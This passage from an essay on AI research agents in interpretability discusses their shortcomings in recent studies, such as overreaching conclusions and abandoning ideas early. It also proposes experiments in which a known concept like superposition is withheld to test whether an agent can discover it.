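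One of the questions, which was close to interpretability, required the agent to find a way to detect when new data fall outside what a model for analysing tables can handle. The agent tried a few signals from the model's internals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that the internals contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An automated review during the project had made almost the same criticism, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics proves little.

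When the units it had chosen didn't work, this agent concluded that there was nothing to find rather than looking for other units. The agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of rethinking their approach. In the other project, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the problems weren't specific to one model. Still, stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

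### Could agents find a better unit?

In the optimistic case, an agent could help people find a new concept even without recognising it itself. FunSearch wrote a program containing a symmetry, which people noticed when they read the code. An interpretability agent could likewise write short programs that predict how a network's output changes when researchers alter its activations. Each program's score would depend on the accuracy of its predictions, with a small penalty for length. If many successful programs grouped activations in the same unfamiliar way, a person could name the grouping and test it on other networks.

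Agents can also try far more candidates than people. Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150. Neural networks are also convenient to study, because researchers can rerun them exactly and change any activation, which nobody can do with a brain.

In the pessimistic case, a new unit may look worse than the old one at first, because researchers have spent years improving tools for finding directions and the first version of any alternative is likely to be crude. An agent that keeps whatever scores best after each short experiment would discard it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study similarly abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests. The programs might also be as unreadable as some of AlphaEvolve's, or there might be no better unit to find. Smith and colleagues doubt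 that networks contain a single correct set of concepts.

The evidence about agents so far supports the pessimistic case, but part of the problem is the evaluators, which people can change. Chen and colleagues found that improving scores on several benchmarks at once produced results that generalised, while improving the score on only one did not. An interpretability agent would probably also need several different tests, including at least one on networks it had not studied.

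### Withholding a known concept

Hassabis's proposed test, in which an AI system with an early knowledge cutoff must rediscover relativity, could be adapted to interpretability. Superposition is a good concept to withhold because it changed the field's unit of analysis and researchers can build small networks that are known to use it.

1. Train a language model only on text from before researchers described superposition.
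2. Give an agent based on it several small networks and tools for reading and changing individual neurons. Ask it to predict how specified changes will affect each network's output.
3. Test its explanation on new networks in which more concepts share the same neurons.
4. Compare it with an otherwise identical agent that has read a description of superposition, and with one that may describe networks only by individual neurons.

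The first agent has found a useful unit if it predicts nearly as well as the agent that has read the description, and much better than the one restricted to neurons. Scoring the predictions also gives credit to an agent that finds a different unit that works equally well. A judge who compared the agent's answer with the 2022 paper might overlook such a unit.

Leakage is a serious problem. Publication dates are unreliable because people edit old web pages, and text written by recent language models can bring later ideas into a supposedly old collection. A tool that plots directions can also reveal the answer, as can a question in the prompt about why one neuron responds to unrelated things.

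Even if every document in the training text were dated correctly, the text would contain much of the answer. In the 1990s, neuroscientists explained cells in the visual cortex with sparse coding, in which a few active elements from a large set represent each image. An agent that applied this idea to language models would make a useful connection between fields, but it would not have invented the unit of analysis from nothing. A cutoff early enough to exclude sparse coding would also exclude most of what the agent needs to know about neural networks, and a model trained on so little text might fail simply because it was weak.

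Kirgis and colleagues' method does not require an old library. Researchers who had developed a new unit but not yet published it could give a current agent their networks and their original question. But nobody would know yet whether the unit was any good, and the researchers might prefer their own unit to the agent's alternative.

A third option is for experimenters to invent an organising scheme, keep it secret, and build networks around it. They would know the right answer, and the agent couldn't have read about it. Success would show that an agent can find an unfamiliar unit when one exists, but not that ordinarily trained language models contain any. The experimenters would need a new scheme for each generation of models, because publishing the results would put the old one into future training data.
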